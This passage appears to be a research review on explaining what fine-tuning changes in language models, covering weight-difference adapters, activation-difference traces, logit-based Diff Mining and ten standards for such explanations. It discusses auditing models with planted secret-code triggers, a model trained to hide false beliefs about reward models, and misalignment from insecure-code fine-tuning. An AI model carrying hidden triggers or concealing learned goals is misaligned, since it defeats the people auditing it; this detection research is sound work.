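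Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to never lose. No one knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, and any small set leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Recognising everyday objects is like Go, because it depends on many particular facts that don't follow from any general principle. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that clowns and children often hold them. A network that uses such facts must have learned them from its data, and no short description of its weights can include them all. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend seeking understanding in the architecture, the objective, the learning rule and the data. The first three fit on a few pages, and although the data do not, we can understand how the learning rule turns them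 into a working network.

They allow that some domains are simple enough for good models, and give the vestibulo-ocular reflex as an example. When the head turns, this reflex turns the eyes the other way, which keeps the image steady. To a first approximation, the whole task is

eye velocity = −g × head velocity,

with the gain g close to 1. If g is too low and experience raises it, a located change that raises g may be nearly all there is to explain. The sea slug's withdrawal reflex is similar, and part of the success in tracing it to synapses may be due to the simplicity of what the animal learned.

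Later work partly supports the argument. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a small language model was not compact overall, but they described one part well enough to rewrite it by hand and change how the model completes emoticons. Lillicrap and Kording had written that a good intermediate language would let people build networks directly, without training. The emoticon edit is a very small step in that direction, but it shows that one function of a network can be described accurately even when the network as a whole has no short description.

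Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. They argue that a network can handle new cases only if it has picked up regularities in its data, and regularities are by definition compressible. In their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", they conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize. They present this as an assumption that research on the insides of networks has to make, not as an established result. The principle covers general procedures, not the thousands of separate facts about balloons and clowns, so it conflicts with the 2019 argument less than it may seem to.

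The argument from compression is also about whole networks, but an explanation of a *change* only has to describe what training added to the original network. In one Qwen model, training just 13 numbers improved its mathematics. Those numbers add very little information, even though they act on billions of weights that nobody can summarise. We should therefore expect short explanations where training redirected existing abilities, but not where it added many unrelated facts.

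Knowing the architecture, objective, learning rule and data has limits too. Drake and Eberstadt knew all four when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, but it was still hard to foresee that a rank-one adapter would cause more misalignment than full fine-tuning. They explain this by a direction for misalignment that the original model already had, which is a property of the trained weights rather than of the training setup.

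### Explanations that name no location

Several recent methods describe what fine-tuning changed without locating the change. In one of them, *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, a model answers questions about its own weight difference. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each with a known new behaviour. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies describe what it has learned, and tested whether the adapter also works on copies that were not used to train it.

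In the main experiment, each copy focused on a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. In a separate experiment, each copy had learned to write news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce the headline those stories were based on. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for Qwen3-4B.

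| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the fine-tuned model without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter does well on the kind of change it was trained to describe and is useless on the other kind. The topic adapter still worked when a different kind of trigger hid the topic, such as an invisible character at a random place in the prompt. But when Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code itself, the adapters failed in all 100 test cases for each of five models. They suspect that naming a response is easier than working backwards from it to the input that triggers it. An auditor using an adapter that names only the response would learn what the model might do but not when, and a structuring cause has to explain the connection between the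 two.

A correct report does not show how the model arrived at it, either. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter responds to the weights or to the activations those weights produce.

These behaviours were all planted. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried similar adapters on 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published for their own purposes. The adapters had to report whether fine-tuning had made a model safer, riskier or neither in areas such as fraud or malware. For versions of Qwen3-14B not used in training, the best adapter was right 73% of the time in areas it had trained on and 56% in new ones. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 65% and 48%. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations did better than the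 adapters in some comparisons and worse in others. Unlike the classifier, the adapters can also describe a change in sentences, and their descriptions were much better than those of models without an adapter.

Some of the researchers who had tested crosscoders tried a simpler method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025). They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Translating the average difference into words gave terms such as "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking. When the researchers added the average difference to the model's activations while it wrote, the model produced text much like the fine-tuning data.

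In a test of how much these traces reveal, an AI agent tried to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With the traces and five test prompts, it identified the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with only 39% when it had 50 prompts but no traces. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the traces and 1% without them.

The explanation for the traces is a good example of the kind that Lillicrap and Kording recommend. If every training text is about baking, the model can lower its loss by leaning a little towards baking whatever the input. Two experiments support this. In the first, the researchers replaced the activations along the trace's direction with the original model's. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training texts less well, and two of the three tested predicted ordinary text better. In the second, the researchers mixed ordinary text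 into the training data. One ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent largely failed, but some of the models also learned the false facts less well.

Training on a broad range of chat data left little or no trace of this kind. The study therefore warns that narrowly fine-tuned models are unusually easy to interpret and may be poor stand-ins for ordinary ones. The warning also applies to research on locating weight changes, because many of its experiments use models trained on one narrow kind of data, such as German answers, invented film casts or insecure code. Narrow training might also produce more compact weight changes than broad training would.

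*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) uses only the models' outputs. It runs the models from before and after fine-tuning on ordinary text and compares their logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. At every position, the method records the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, typically the top 100, and then counts which tokens it recorded most often. For example, the score for "cake" may rise in a sentence about football, although the word remains far too unlikely for the model to write it there.

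This worked better than the activation differences at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. Kocher and colleagues also applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The most frequent tokens related to about a third of these beliefs. They included "chocolate", for the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, and "Kotlin", for a belief about code in the programming language Kotlin. With Spanish or multilingual text, they also included colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

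However, a token indicates a subject, not what the model has learned about it. A reader can't infer from "Kotlin" the model's belief that reward models penalise one particular Kotlin construction. Matching tokens to a known list of beliefs is also easier than guessing the beliefs from the tokens. A useful control would be to take the top tokens from an unrelated fine-tuned model and count how many of the 52 beliefs they seem to match.

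None of these methods explains how the network produces its new behaviour, but they can help us find out by revealing behaviours we had not noticed. We have to notice a behaviour before we can measure it, and any search for the responsible weights needs such a measure. For example, if Diff Mining shows that the scores for "chocolate" have risen, we can rank the weight changes by how much each one raises those scores.

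### Ten standards for explaining a change

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose that an explanation of changed behaviour should always compare the model before and after the change, and should treat the difference itself as the thing to explain. They set ten standards:

1. Both models face the same prompts and measurements.
2. The explanation names the components that differ, such as layers, attention heads or circuits.
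3. It picks out differences that go with the new behaviour, not ones that also occur when behaviour stays the same.
4. It holds up when the prompts or the training run vary slightly.
5. A placebo control shows that it is specific to the intervention.
6. It makes causal predictions that experiments can refute.
7. It identifies something that people can use to correct the behaviour without much other damage.
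8. It establishes when during training the change began.
9. It links every claim to the data, prompts and settings behind it.
10. It is intelligible to its audience and separates correlations from causal findings.

Their experiment with bad medical advice shows why it matters to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. They measured how strongly each word of a prompt influenced the answer. In the fine-tuned model alone, "headache" stood out, but the comparison showed that the influence of "mild" had grown most, which fits the model's new habit of playing down symptoms. They also looked for concepts in the activations and listed the 20 that had changed most. Eight of these had become weaker, and none of the eight was among the 20 most active concepts in the fine-tuned model, so someone with only that model would probably have missed them.

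Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations at the third-to-last layer with the original model's raised the rate of recommendations to seek urgent help by 11.8 percentage points. The same replacement at an early layer had no significant effect. This is good causal evidence about activations, but it does not locate the changed weights.

They also searched for the training examples that would push the weights in the direction that most favours one harmful answer. The top match described possible symptoms of a heart attack, blamed them on anxiety or muscle strain, and advised waiting. This begins to explain why training produced the behaviour. Removing such examples and repeating the training would show whether they were responsible.

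Ciaperoni and colleagues consider the objection that testing a model's behaviour is enough, without explaining it. They answer that only with an explanation can people anticipate the next change and make a precise correction. Their experiments support the claim about correction better than the claim about anticipation. They shifted the fine-tuned model's answers towards safer advice by pushing its activations away from a direction that distinguished the two models. A convincing test of the claim about anticipation would use an explanation of one change to predict an effect of the next round of training before anyone had observed it.

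Location is only one of the ten standards, and for outsiders who can't see inside a model, Ciaperoni and colleagues instead accept an account of which kinds of prompt the change affects. A weight change that passed every test of reversion, retention and specificity would meet much of what the standards require. None of the standards explicitly requires an account of the steps between the prompt and the answer, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do. They call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the activations that the network computes at each layer.
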